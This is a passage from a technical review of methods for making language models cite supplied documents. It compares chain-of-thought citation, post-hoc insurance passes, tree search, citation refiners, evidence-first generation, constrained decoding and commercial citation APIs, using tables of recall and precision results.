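Small models often have trouble producing citation markers at all. In Abbas and colleagues' experiment, the smallest Qwen model cited only 12% of the claims it took from the passages, compared with 53% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 94% for the 3-billion-parameter model, all with the same prompt and passages. The researchers attribute this to weak adherence to the citation format. The two smallest models rarely cited claims, whether these came from memory or from the passages, which fits that explanation better than the idea that models cite only claims with enough support.

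Stricter formats cause more failures. Yeginbergen and colleagues required a document's identifier and a word-for-word quotation after every claim. With prompting alone, the models named the right document but gave no supporting quotation about 13% of the time on the biomedical questions. When a program checked the structure, the model got up to three retries. On ASQA, the output still failed after the last retry around 40% of the time, and the system returned a refusal without citations. Some of the documents may have contained nothing suitable to quote, so the format may not have caused all of these failures.

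The models also tended to write one or two unsupported sentences before they began citing, especially on yes/no questions. With a limit of 1,500 tokens, starting late left less room for citations.

Saxena and colleagues set a much tighter limit of 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. Their zero-shot generation-time prompt also asked for a list of references that repeated each cited sentence word for word, so every extra citation used up part of that limit. It required each marker to be inside a pair of special tags, whereas the post-hoc prompt asked only for a number in brackets. A strict pattern-matching program then read the markers and could miss citations that a person would recognise. These conditions probably lowered the generation-time scores by an unknown amount.

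Format failures also occur in larger models. Galat and Rizoiu checked 20 sample articles from another system, K2-V2-Instruct, and found that the citation format failed in 5 of them. Hirsch and colleagues found that MS-Agent, a deep research system built on GPT-5 models, sometimes cited the codes of its own internal notes. They discarded those citations because the codes mean nothing to a reader.

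A small model may have low citation recall because it makes unsupported claims, not because it omits citations. TrajectoryKit, another system that Hirsch and colleagues tested, runs on a 20-billion-parameter open model and had a citation recall of only 7.1%. In its reports, 95% of the errors were statements that its input didn't support, often a made-up statistic with a real source attached. Fixing the format or asking for more citations would do little to correct these errors.

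### Which causes depend on citing while writing

A post-hoc pass can return to finished sentences, which generation-time citation by definition cannot do. It can also avoid the competition for space, because it adds markers only after the answer is complete.

The other causes can affect either approach. Any system that decides whether a source is good enough has a threshold, and Chaganti's repairs produced high precision and low coverage on finished text. In a post-hoc system, the number of sources per claim is often just a setting, for example one in Gao and colleagues' program and three in *MedCite*. A program that inserts markers won't get their format wrong, but a language model doing the same job might.

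A poor search also limits both approaches, but a post-hoc system has an advantage over a model that receives its documents once at the start, because it can search again using the wording of each finished sentence. A deep research agent can narrow this difference by running more searches before it writes.

The disadvantage specific to generation-time citation is mostly that it can't repair omissions when the right source was available. These omissions can be common. In AI-Q, dropped citations made up nearly half of the orchestrator's errors, but adding one sentence to the prompt removed most of them while the orchestrator still cited as it wrote.

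## Reasoning before citing, and a second pass for uncited sentences

Adding one instruction prevented most of the dropped citations in AI-Q. Developers can also have the model work out which documents are relevant before it answers, or use a second pass to find uncited sentences in the finished answer, and a much-cited method from 2024 does both.

### Writing out the steps first

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write intermediate steps before its answer. The prompt includes either a worked example or an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". Researchers developed the technique in 2022 and used it mainly on arithmetic and logic problems.

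It could help with citing because a model can't see the text still to come but can see everything it has already written. If the model first writes notes r about the question q and the documents D, it then draws the answer from

P(answer | r, q, D)

and a note that document 3 gives the date of the treaty makes `[3]` more likely after the sentence about the treaty.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Improves Text Generation with Citations in Large Language Models*, adapted the technique to the ALCE benchmark. Their prompt describes four steps:

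1. Read the question and each document, and decide which documents help to answer it.
2. For each relevant document, write one statement that answers part of the question, and cite that document.
3. If two statements entail each other, drop one and give its citations to the other.
4. Put the remaining statements in a sensible order and join them.

Take the question "When did the US break away from England?" again. In step 1, the model should keep all three documents. In step 2, it might write:

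- The US declared independence on July 2, 1776 `[1]`.
- Congress officially adopted the Declaration on July 4, 1776 `[2]`.
- The Treaty of Paris followed on September 3, 1783 `[3]`.

Step 3 changes nothing here because none of these statements implies another. If a fourth document also gave July 2 as the date, its statement would duplicate the first, and the merged statement would end in `[1][4]`. Each of those two documents would support the statement by itself, so ALCE would count both citations as precise. Step 4 orders the statements by date. The reference answer also joins the first two into one sentence ending in `[1][2]`.

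Ji and colleagues use the same question to illustrate two errors they wanted to prevent. In one, the model leaves out July 4 and never cites document 2, although every sentence it writes has a citation. In the other, it includes the treaty but omits `[3]`. Step 2 should help with both, because it has the model take a statement from every relevant document and attach the source immediately.

It isn't clear that the models wrote these steps out. The paper's diagram shows the steps only in the worked example. After the new question and its documents, the prompt goes straight to the word "Answer". At least one output contained the phrase "Therefore, the answer is that", which suggests some written reasoning. But if most outputs were plain answers, the experiment mainly tested whether a description of the procedure helps.

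### The Citation Insurance Mechanism

Ji and colleagues found that models still left some sentences uncited, so they added a second pass, which they call the Citation Insurance Mechanism:

1. Split the finished answer into sentences.
2. Search each sentence for an opening bracket followed by a digit.
3. If the sentence contains one, keep it unchanged.
4. If it doesn't, try to add a citation to one or more of the documents already in the prompt.
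5. Join the sentences again.

Ji and colleagues tried two versions of step 4. In the language-model version, the model that wrote the answer gets a few examples and the uncited sentence. It can add several citations or none. In the search version, a search model picks the document that best matches the sentence, so it always adds one citation. The language-model version gave better citation precision on all three ALCE datasets and better recall on two. They used it in their other experiments.

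Both versions can add citations to sentences that need none. When none of the documents is relevant, the model tends to write "I cannot answer the question with the provided documents." The language-model version tends to cite every document for this sentence, and the search version cites one. This happens because both versions treat every uncited sentence as missing a citation. *ReCite* (2026), a system for academic writing, instead trains a separate component to predict where a citation belongs. Other components then search for a paper and check it.

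The insurance pass also skips any sentence that already has a marker, so it can raise the citation rate but can't repair bad citations. It would not correct `[2]` after the Treaty of Paris, or add document 2 to an answer that never mentions July 4.

The second pass works on a finished answer, so the method is a hybrid of generation-time and post-hoc citation. Saxena and colleagues used the method as their advanced example of generation-time citation, though they mention this insurance step. Both methods in their main comparison therefore included a post-hoc pass.

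### How much each part helped

Ji and colleagues tested models that are several generations old, so the scores themselves are out of date. On ASQA, with three retrieved documents per question, the full method raised LLaMA-2-70B's citation recall from 62.7% to 70.2% and its precision from 58.4% to 69.8%. For LLaMA-13B, recall rose from 10.6% to 17.9%, but precision fell from 26.9% to 25.4%.

That slip was unusual. Across six models and four ways of supplying the documents, recall rose in all 24 comparisons on ASQA and precision rose in 23. If the method had only made the models cite more readily, recall would have risen but precision would have fallen, so the method seems to have improved the citations themselves.

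Ji and colleagues also tested the prompt and the second pass separately. Each pair in the table gives recall, then precision, on ASQA.

| Model | Neither | Second pass only | Reasoning prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | 59.6 / 53.4 | 62.8 / 54.4 | 64.1 / 57.0 | 66.5 / 59.2 |
| LLaMA-33B | 19.9 / 23.4 | 20.2 / 24.0 | 23.3 / 26.4 | 24.4 / 27.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 63.7 / 58.1 | 63.3 / 58.9 | 69.1 / 67.9 | 70.2 / 69.8 |

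Most of the gain came from the reasoning prompt, which left only 0.52% to 4.47% of statements on ASQA uncited. Even if the second pass found a source that fully supported every one of those statements, it could raise recall by at most 4.47 percentage points.

So few statements were uncited that missing citations can't explain the low scores either. LLaMA-33B had a recall of 23.3% with the reasoning prompt alone, so about three quarters of its cited sentences lacked adequate support.

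Prompt wording also mattered. When Ji and colleagues described the same four steps in five ways, LLaMA-2-70B's scores varied considerably, so another team using its own wording might get quite different results.

### Why the 2025 retest went both ways

Saxena and colleagues retested the method on Llama 3.1 8B. Their tables also include scores for plain retrieval, in which the model cites as it writes but without the reasoning steps. Each cell gives the score for plain retrieval, then for chain-of-thought citation.

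| Dataset | Precision (%) | Coverage (%) | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 42.2 → 23.9 | 34.0 → 37.2 | 6.5 → 17.2 |
| LongBench-Cite | 16.3 → 15.5 | 57.7 → 65.2 | 5.5 → 17.5 |
| REASONS | 26.8 → 24.4 | 80.2 → 97.0 | 4.1 → 9.6 |
| FEVER | 78.1 → 100.0 | 70.2 → 27.2 | 3.0 → 3.4 |

Reasoning raised coverage and lowered precision on three of the four datasets. It had the opposite effect on FEVER, the source of the claim that generation-time citation is precise but sparse.

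Saxena and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the tasks suggest a reason. An ALCE question usually needs several statements. A model that writes one statement for every document it considers relevant will cite more documents, including some weak ones, which raises coverage and lowers precision. A FEVER item is a single short claim, so there is nothing to merge or put in order, and only the first step, deciding whether a document is relevant, can still affect the result. If the model often decides that no document is relevant, it will cite rarely and accurately.

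The problem with this account is that the insurance pass should have caught the uncited claims. If coverage on FEVER is roughly a citation rate, the pass either left about 73% of the claims uncited or didn't run. The timings make the second possibility more plausible. Chain-of-thought citation took only 0.4 seconds longer than plain retrieval on FEVER, compared with 10.7 seconds longer on ALCE, so the model can't have written much extra text on FEVER. Coverage may also measure something other than a citation rate.

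The ALCE result also conflicts with the original paper. Ji and colleagues found gains in both precision and recall, but both fell in the retest. The retest used a different set-up, numbering individual sentences instead of 100-word passages and scoring citations against a list of correct ones. If its 256-token limit included the reasoning, it also left less room for the answer.

Reasoning may also make it harder for models to copy accurately from the documents. *RecaLLM* (2026) tested this by having models solve a maths problem and then look up a value in a dictionary of more than 200 entries. Even when they solved the problem correctly, they frequently wrote the wrong value. A model that cites a document has to copy its number in the same way. One possible remedy is for the model to copy the evidence into its reasoning when it needs it, as in the training examples for *REFACT* (2026), which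 restate supporting text word for word inside numbered tags.

### What the notes should contain

*CoTAR* (Berchansky, Fleischer and colleagues, 2024) compares three kinds of notes that a model can write before answering. Span notes copy the relevant words from each passage, sentence notes summarise how each passage answers the question, and passage notes just list the relevant passages. The study combines each kind with answers that cite at the span, sentence or passage level. Span citations are word-for-word quotations with a passage number, while sentence citations are close to ALCE's format.

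The table gives GPT-4's average citation score on QuoteSum, a set of questions with human-written answers made partly of quotations. The averages combine different measures, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Level of citation | No notes | Span notes | Sentence notes | Passage notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Span | 77.8 | 81.9 | 77.8 | 80.6 |
| Sentence | 75.8 | 76.9 | 79.1 | 77.3 |
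| Passage | 68.3 | 67.1 | 66.5 | 67.7 |

Notes worked best when they matched the form of the citation, except at the passage level, where all three kinds of notes lowered the score. With span notes, 89.9% of the quotations in span-level answers matched the source exactly, up from 81.2% without notes. With sentence notes, the figure fell to 69.7%, probably because the model was quoting its own summaries instead of the source.

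Notes can make an answer more selective. For example, when asked what GPI stands for, a Mistral 7B model trained without notes gave three expansions, including "Georgia Budget and Policy Institute". The version trained with span notes gave only the expected answer, "general paralysis of the insane". On average, though, notes helped this small model less reliably. Its span-citation score rose from 68.4 to 74.8 on MS MARCO, a dataset of search queries, but fell from 83.0 to 82.2 on QuoteSum.

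Berchansky and colleagues combine precision and recall into F1, so their results don't show whether notes led the models to cite more claims or to choose better sources. They also report how closely the cited passages matched those in the human answers, a measure that penalises both missing and extra sources. GPT-4's score on this measure improved by at most 1.4 points at any of the three levels.

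### Models that reason by default

Many newer models learn during training to write out reasoning before they answer, so developers no longer need to prompt for it. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (Mobini, Algaba and Ginis, 2026) is the cleanest test of whether more of this reasoning helps. The researchers gave GPT-5.5 the title, abstract and other details of 1,000 papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each, once at low reasoning effort and once at high.

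A program could match 84.8% of the references to a real publication at high effort, compared with 78.3% at low effort, a gain of 6.5 points (95% interval 5.8 to 7.3). The rate rose in every field of research. The share of references with no acceptable match fell from 12.4% to 6.8%.

However, the model was citing from memory, without documents. The matching program checked whether each publication existed, not whether it supported a claim. The prompt fixed the number of references at 20, so the experiment couldn't show whether more reasoning makes a model cite more or less often.

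Mobini and colleagues also read GPT-5.5's summaries of its reasoning. At high effort, the summaries contained more expressions of caution and more mentions of checking details. But at a given level of effort, papers whose summaries mentioned more checking did not consistently have more verifiable references.

Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure*, tested how well 18 models cite supplied documents. Ten of the models reason before answering. Each question came with about 20 documents, and the researchers knew which documents the answer required. They scored citations only when the model answered correctly, so a low score means the model found the answer but failed to cite all the evidence for it.

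Their example is a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document says that Kinshasa is the capital, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on March 28, 2004. A reader needs both to check the answer, but models tended to cite the document containing the date and omit the one identifying the capital. Every model scored lower on questions that need several documents than on those that need one, and most models cited too few documents.

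Reasoning models didn't have a clear advantage over others of similar size. Qwen3-14B reasons before citing, while Phi-4 does not. On MuSiQue, whose questions need two to four documents, Phi-4 cited 75.4% of the necessary documents and Qwen3-14B cited 69.7%. On NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news, Qwen3-14B did better, with 79.7% to Phi-4's 72.2%. GPT-5.2 had the best scores on both (87.0% and 93.8%), but it differs from the smaller models in much more than reasoning.

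*CiteGuard* (2025) describes an agent that searches for the right paper to cite. The paper compares DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with Kimi-K2, which does not reason first. In the printed example, only DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered its first choice. The two models chose different papers, and human assessors accepted both.

None of these experiments compares one model with and without reasoning while it cites supplied documents, so we can't tell from them whether reasoning changes citation rate, precision or both.

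### Searching over several drafts

Reasoning gives the model a plan, but it still can't replace a sentence that turned out badly. Li and Ng (2024), in *Think&Cite*, addressed this by having the model write several versions of each sentence and keep the ones that lead to the best answer. Their system treats partial answers as branches of a tree and repeats four steps, up to 30 times:

1. Select a partial answer to extend.
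2. Write a search query for the next sentence, retrieve three passages, and rewrite the query if the passages are unhelpful. Then write the sentence with up to three citations. The system does this for three alternative sentences.
3. Score each extended answer for the quality of its text and its citations.
4. Use the new score to update the average score of every earlier point on that branch.

To select a branch in step 1, the system computes

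UCT(s) = V(s) + w √(ln N(p) / N(s))

for each candidate s. V(s) is the average score of the answers that pass through s so far, N(s) is the number of times the system has visited s, and N(p) is the number of visits to the point before it. The second term is large for branches that the system has rarely tried, so a promising but neglected branch still gets a chance. Li and Ng set w, which controls the weight of this term, to 0.2.

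They tested the system with GPT-4o on ASQA, using ALCE's rules.

| Method | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 68.5 | 75.6 |
| Best of four complete answers | 83.4 | 82.3 |
| Think&Cite without the tree search | 78.2 | 75.0 |
| Think&Cite without the citation score | 81.3 | 80.4 |
| Full Think&Cite | 89.5 | 87.1 |

With plain retrieval, GPT-4o had higher precision than recall. Searching separately for each sentence, without the tree, raised recall by about 10 points and left precision almost unchanged. This may be because each sentence had new passages to cite. The full system raised both measures and included more of the expected facts (50.1%, up from 41.3%).

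The highest scores are partly circular, though, because the citation score in step 3 is ALCE's own precision and recall, computed with the same entailment model used to grade the final answer. The system can therefore raise its score by finding sentences that this particular model labels as supported. The version without the citation score is a fairer test, and it still beat plain retrieval by 13 points on recall and 5 on precision.

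Writing four complete answers and keeping the one with the highest citation recall took less computation and achieved 15 points of the full system's 21-point gain in recall, although this method, like the full system, selects by the measure used for grading. Think&Cite may write up to 90 candidate sentences for an answer of at most six, and Li and Ng say that the computation required limited their experiments. Scores fell when the system rewrote its search queries more than a certain number of times.

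### Changing the citations and leaving the text alone

A second pass can also revise an answer's existing citations. Qian and colleagues trained a Mistral 7B model to do this for a method called Generate-then-Refine. The refiner receives the question, the documents and one sentence of the answer, and outputs only the numbers of the documents that the sentence should cite. A program then replaces the old markers with these numbers. The refiner can add or remove citations but can't alter the text, and it adds little computation because its output is short.

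Training the refiner required examples of sentences with correct citations. The researchers first took answers from WebGLM-QA, an existing dataset, and randomly added or deleted citations to create errors for the refiner to fix. This failed because the original citations had a recall of only 73.8% and a precision of only 69.5%. They then removed the citations, tried every combination of documents for each sentence, and used an entailment model to find the combinations that supported it.

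The refiner helped weak models most. On ASQA, by ALCE's rules, it more than doubled Llama 2 7B's citation recall, to 42.3%, and doubled its precision, to 67.3%. For Llama 3 8B, which already cited much better, precision rose by 3 points while recall fell by 2.

Precision improved more than recall for most of the models, so this second pass did more to remove bad citations than to fill gaps. Llama 3 8B's recall fell under the original rules but rose from 68.5% to 71.3% under the researchers' revised rules. However, under the revised rules the refiner could raise recall just by removing the citation from a sentence that the documents don't support.

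Qian and colleagues used an entailment model both to supply the training examples and to score the results, so the refiner might have learned to produce what that model scores highly. To check this, they also scored some answers with GPT-3.5. Its scores were quite different, but it also gave the refined citations better scores.

Prompting an untrained model to act as the refiner significantly reduced citation quality. Ji and colleagues had more success with a prompted second pass, probably because it changed only the few sentences with no citation. A refiner reconsiders every sentence, so a weak one can spoil many correct citations.

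Newer models may be better at this kind of checking. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) tested how well recent models, including GPT-6.1, classify the ways a scientific citation can misrepresent its source. With reasoning on, they were best at recognising citations that their source gives no evidence for, with F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.99. Reasoning added little in this category. Reasoning could even hide an error, because models tended to correct a wrong name in their reasoning before judging the citation.

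## Choosing the evidence first and restricting what the decoder may write

A second pass that changes only the citation markers cannot fix a sentence that no document supports. A model that picks its evidence before it writes can write each sentence to suit that evidence. Developers can also restrict the decoder, the program that picks each token from the model's probabilities, so that it cannot misquote a source or cite a document that doesn't exist.

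### Why the order matters

Write s for a sentence, e for the evidence cited for it, q for the question and D for the documents. A model that writes the sentence first draws the pair from

P(s | q, D) × P(e | s, q, D)

and a model that picks the evidence first draws it from

P(e | q, D) × P(s | e, q, D)

Suppose a passage gives the date of the Treaty of Paris but not the place, and the model can supply the place, the Hôtel d'York, from its training. If the model writes a sentence with both facts, the passage supports only the date. The model is more likely to write about the date alone if it has just copied out the line that gives it.

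By the rules of probability, the two products are equal, so a model with perfectly consistent probabilities would produce the same pairs in either order. Any benefit from the order itself must come from real models being better at fitting a sentence to a quotation than at finding a quotation for a sentence. Choosing evidence first also lets the developer hide the documents once the model has made its choice, so that the model writes the sentence from e without seeing the rest of D.

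Menick and colleagues had GopherCite write the claim before the evidence because this order let them compute the probability of an answer by itself and let the model look for evidence for a claim that someone else had written.

### Picking passages, then writing a sentence from each group

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, divided the task into three steps:

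1. The model copies out the pieces of the documents that answer the question or, for a summary, the most important ones. A program looks for each piece in the documents and drops any it can't find.
2. The model sorts the pieces into ordered groups, one for each sentence it will write.
3. The model writes one sentence from each group, with its earlier sentences in view. The group becomes the sentence's citation.

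The citation is set before the sentence is written, so the model can't leave it out. The researchers tested this with Google's Gemini on answering questions and summarizing several articles, and compared it with an ALCE-style prompt that has the model cite whole documents as it writes. The table gives results for the version that combines steps 2 and 3, the only one they showed to human raters.

| Measure | Questions, citing while writing | Questions, evidence first | Summaries, citing while writing | Summaries, evidence first |
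|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported sentences, entailment model (%) | 49.8 | 89.3 | 88.7 | 72.8 |
| Supported sentences, human raters (%) | 87.6 | 94.4 | 89.3 | 79.9 |
| Sentences with no citation (%) | 26.9 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Cited text per sentence (tokens) | 2,153 | 48 | 844 | 75 |
| Time to check (seconds) | 59 | 35 | 47 | 22 |

On questions, the human raters found a much smaller advantage than the entailment model did. If 26.9% of sentences had no citation, at most 73.1% could have had support, so the raters' figure of 87.6% probably covers only the cited sentences. In that case, much of the benefit on questions came from citing every sentence. The entailment model may also have had trouble with citations more than 2,000 tokens long.

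On summaries, choosing evidence first lowered support. Raters marked 109 sentences as unsupported, but about 42% of these had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence as the selected piece or in an adjacent one. In step 3 the model still saw the documents, with the selected pieces highlighted, so it could use details from the surrounding text. A citation to the whole document would have covered those details. Readers had a much shorter passage to check and took about half as long, but the passage was more often incomplete.

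The method needs several calls to the model, which makes it slower, and a poor selection in step 1 can affect everything after it.

### Hiding the documents from the writer

*Ground Every Sentence* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes ReClaim, a system in which the model alternates between copying one or more sentences from the passages and writing a claim based on them.

The full version uses two fine-tuned copies of Llama 3 8B. One takes the question, the passages and everything written so far, and picks the next quotation. The other writes the next claim using only the quotations and claims so far. The researchers made about 13,000 training examples by using a much larger Llama model to match each clause of an answer to the smallest set of source sentences that supported it. They then used an entailment model to remove poor matches.

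Each pair of percentages in the table shows citation recall, measured with an entailment model, followed by the share of expected facts that the answer contained.

| Method | ASQA | ELI5 | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, prompted, claim first | 74.5 / 48.9 | 57.8 / 21.3 | 66.7 / 20.5 |
| ChatGPT, prompted, quotation first | 72.5 / 52.6 | 68.6 / 17.8 | 72.7 / 14.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted, claim first | 54.7 / 55.2 | 42.8 / 20.5 | 51.4 / 20.2 |
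| Llama 3 8B, prompted, quotation first | 77.7 / 50.7 | 78.3 / 17.9 | 79.8 / 12.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained, one model | 68.2 / 53.3 | 69.4 / 19.9 | 70.0 / 16.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained, two models | 92.1 / 53.5 | 89.9 / 17.8 | 90.1 / 14.0 |

With prompting alone, quoting first raised Llama's recall by 23 to 36 points. ChatGPT's recall rose on two datasets and fell slightly on the third. These comparisons understate the benefit because the quotation-first versions cite single sentences, while the claim-first versions cite whole passages, which contain more text that might support a claim.

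Quoting first isn't enough by itself. The single trained model also does this, but its recall on ASQA is over 20 points below that of the two-model version. Xia and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that the claim writer in the two-model version doesn't see the passages. A further test supports this only in part. When an untrained Llama model saw just the latest quotation and summarised it, recall on ASQA was 94.5%, but the answers contained only 33.0% of the expected facts. When it also saw its earlier claims and had to continue from them, recall fell to 70.5%, although the passages were still hidden. The model's own earlier text can evidently lead it away from the quotation, and training the claim writer seems to prevent most of this.

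The entailment model that filtered the training data also scored the results, which probably favours the trained versions. In a separate check, GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answers agreed with the passages as a whole, and ReClaim again scored highest. ReClaim also had higher recall than FRONT, another method that trains models to quote first.

Every sentence in ReClaim's answers has a citation, compared with 84.1% of sentences on ExpertQA for the ALCE method. But on all three datasets, the answers contain fewer of the expected facts than answers from the same model prompted to write claims first (14.0% compared with 20.2% on ExpertQA). A claim-first model can write a fact it has no source for and leave it uncited, while a quotation-first model tends to omit the fact. Some of the gain in citation recall therefore comes from leaving out content. The format also attaches quotations to sentences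 that don't need them, works poorly for conclusions drawn from several sources, and more than doubles the length of the output.

Worledge and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they varied how closely answers followed their sources. The most literal answers were lists of extracts. In the next version, the model joined quotations into an answer in which 82% of the words were quoted. As answers moved from extracts to free rewriting, people rated them up to 200% more useful, but the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as half and checking took up to three times as long.

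### Setting the probability of a token to zero

A model can make mistakes when it copies a quotation. When Xia and colleagues used only a prompt to get Llama to quote first, between 72% and 78% of the quoted text matched the passages. GopherCite's largest model produced perfect quotations about 75% of the time after its first round of training.

Constrained decoding prevents these mistakes. Before each token, a program works out the set A of tokens that the rules allow. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1:

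p′(i) = p(i) / Σ p(j), with the sum over the tokens j in A

Suppose the input has three documents and the model has just opened a citation marker. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to the number 7, 0.3 to 3, and 0.1 each to 1 and 2. Since there is no document 7, the program removes that option and rescales the probabilities to 0.6 for 3 and 0.2 each for 1 and 2. The marker will now point to a real document, but that document may have nothing to do with the claim. A simple check would have caught `[7]` as an error, but now the reader gets a working link with no sign that the citation might be wrong.

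In GopherCite, the rules depend on which part of the output the model is writing. Special symbols mark the boundaries between parts, and a program uses them to move between seven states:

1. **Start.** Any token is allowed.
2. **Inside a claim.** Any token is allowed.
3. **After a claim.** The model must open a document title.
4. **Inside a title.** The model must copy the title of a supplied document.
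5. **After a title.** The model must open a quotation.
6. **Inside a quotation.** The model may continue the text it is copying, jump to another place in the documents, or end the quotation.
7. **After a quotation.** Any token is allowed, and the model may open a new claim.

State 6 allows jumps, so a quotation can join separate fragments, each copied exactly. One of the examples in the prompt does this, with an ellipsis between the fragments.

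ReClaim's constraint allows only whole sentences from the passages. A program splits the passages into sentences and arranges them in a prefix tree, where sentences share a path as long as their tokens match. If one sentence begins "The Treaty of Paris was signed" and another "The Treaty of Paris ended", the model can choose between them only after "Paris". It then has to copy the chosen sentence to the end. Constrained decoding still runs left to right, so the model can't go back if it takes the wrong branch.

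An exact quotation can still be poor evidence. Menick and colleagues prompted a Gopher model that had not been trained for the task to answer ELI5 questions and support its answers with quotations produced by constrained decoding. Human raters found only 20.7% of the responses both plausible and supported. When the model wrote only the answer and a program attached the most similar sentences from the source, the figure was 42.1%, though the answers may also have differed in quality, since the score includes plausibility. Training the model and choosing the best of 16 attempts raised the score to 66.9% for the resulting system, GopherCite, so most of its success came from learning which quotations to pick.

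### FullCite: prompting, constraining and repairing

Yeginbergen and colleagues compared constraints with two alternatives on newer models. Their system, FullCite, writes each claim first and then gives a document's identifier and a word-for-word quotation. It has three versions:

- **Prompted.** The model gets instructions and nothing enforces them.
- **Constrained.** A program tracks whether the model is writing a claim, an identifier or a quotation, and allows only tokens that fit.
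- **Aligned afterwards.** The model writes freely. If a quotation is slightly wrong, a program replaces it with the most similar text in the document that the model named.

The alignment program measures similarity by dividing the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.7. In one case the model wrote "responsive" where the source had "responsible". The two versions share 13 of 15 distinct words, a similarity of 0.87, which is above the cut-off, so the program could repair the quotation.

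The table compares each version's citations with reference answers. Each pair gives the F1 for choosing the right documents, then the F1 for quoting the right text.

| Dataset | Model | Prompted | Constrained | Aligned afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Qwen3-8B | 33.87 / 12.80 | 74.59 / 55.11 | 80.98 / 61.87 |
| ASQA | Gemma 3 12B | 18.16 / 12.42 | 39.43 / 29.99 | 53.17 / 41.80 |
| BioASQ | Qwen3-8B | 58.08 / 6.18 | 43.37 / 17.35 | 49.25 / 24.23 |
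| BioASQ | Gemma 3 12B | 36.57 / 28.84 | 38.91 / 20.76 | 43.37 / 20.90 |
| ExpertQA | Qwen3-8B | 56.42 / 5.56 | 65.80 / 27.23 | 53.92 / 28.44 |
| ExpertQA | Gemma 3 12B | 42.15 / 16.01 | 56.06 / 27.34 | 44.18 / 30.13 |

On ASQA, both enforced versions did far better than prompting. Alignment had a higher quotation score than constrained decoding in all six comparisons, though by only 0.14 points in one. Fixing the model's small mistakes afterward seems to work at least as well as preventing them.

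Alignment can't be the whole explanation, however, because it changes only the words of a quotation, and Qwen's score for choosing the right documents also rose, from 33.87 to 80.98. The retries probably account for much of this. Both enforced versions retry invalid output and eventually refuse to answer. They refused 42% of ASQA questions with alignment and 57% with constraints. If the averages leave out refused questions, the enforced versions may have scored well partly by skipping hard ones. In the constrained version, each retry also raises the temperature by 0.5, from 0.7 to as much as 2.2, which makes the wording of the claims much more random.

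Results on the other datasets were mixed. On BioASQ, alignment improved Qwen's quotations but lowered its document score, and did the opposite for Gemma. On ExpertQA, both enforced versions improved both models' quotations, but alignment slightly lowered Qwen's document score.

Other methods found the right text more often on every dataset. On ASQA, a program that searched for evidence after the model answered reached a quotation score of 75.07. ReClaim with Qwen reached 43.96 on BioASQ and 33.55 on ExpertQA, but it scored much lower with Gemma. Yeginbergen and colleagues describe ReClaim as writing the claim before the evidence, the reverse of the original design, so their results may not test quoting first.

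Constraints did not reduce the models' preference for the first documents. On BioASQ, the first two of the five documents received 81.8% of citations with prompting, 83.9% with constraints and 82.3% with alignment. This is expected, since the constraints still allow the model to cite any of the five.

Enforcement did make the models cite sources more often on yes/no questions, which they tend to answer with a bare yes or no. On BioASQ, the citation rate for these questions rose from 35.6% to over 90%, but the F1 for the answers fell from 82 to 64 with constraints and to 69 with alignment. The required format may have made the answers worse. Yeginbergen and colleagues instead treat the prompted version's higher F1 as an artefact of its missing citations, but a correct "yes" is still correct without a source. Refusals were 5% or less on this dataset, so they are unlikely to explain the whole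 drop.

### What a constraint can guarantee

A constraint that works as intended guarantees that the cited source is one the system supplied and that the quotation is exact. It can't guarantee that the quotation supports the claim, because the decoder only compares strings. For example, it would allow an exact quotation about the Declaration of Independence after a claim about the Treaty of Paris.

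An exact quotation also does not make a claim true. GopherCite showed no improvement on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, because a model can find a source for many false statements.

Guaranteeing that every claim has a citation is also difficult. The rules can require a citation before the next claim begins, as FullCite's do, but the decoder doesn't identify individual claims, so the model could put five facts before one quotation. GopherCite's rules allow ordinary text without citations outside the marked claims.

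Forcing a citation can lower precision too, because the model must cite even when no source fits well. On ExpertQA, FullCite's duplication rate rose from zero to about 26% once the system enforced citations, which suggests that the models often repeated a citation when there was no better one available.

### How Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere handle citations

Commercial systems can get exact quotations without the model copying them. Anthropic's *Citations*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, describes splitting documents into sentences before the model answers. The model writes its citations in a standard format, and software turns each one into the quoted text and its location. Developers don't pay for the quoted text as output, so the model apparently writes only a pointer and the software copies the text. Simon Willison, who tried the feature when it was new, compares it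 to a pattern Matt Yeung had named "Deterministic Quoting".

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Citations* guaranteed that citations would contain valid pointers to the supplied documents. The later version omits that promise and tells developers who extract data field by field to check that each field has a citation, because the system doesn't guarantee one. If a prompt asks only for JSON, a structured data format, the response may contain few citations or none.

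OpenAI leaves more of the work to developers. In its citation formatting guide, it recommends markers similar to those its models saw in training and warns that unfamiliar formats cause errors, especially when the model does little reasoning or the task is hard. The model writes a source's identifier, and the developer's code finds the matching document. The suggested prompt tells the model never to invent identifiers, but the model can still do so. Developers can enforce this rule with citeformer, a software library that has OpenAI's models return each segment of text with a list of citation numbers and restricts those numbers to the sources supplied.

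One of OpenAI's suggested prompts also has the model put citations at the end of each paragraph unless the paragraph is long. A scorer that applies each citation only to the sentence before it would count most of such a paragraph as uncited.

Cohere offers both generation-time and post-hoc citation. According to Cohere's *RAG Citations*, the default "accurate" mode writes the whole answer and then adds citations to specific parts of it, while the "fast" mode adds them as the model writes. Cohere warns that the fast mode's citations are slightly less precise, which is the opposite of the usual claim that generation-time citation is more precise. However, Cohere gives no figures, and it describes the accurate mode as attaching citations to the right words of the answer, which doesn't show that the sources support those words any better.

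## Models trained to cite

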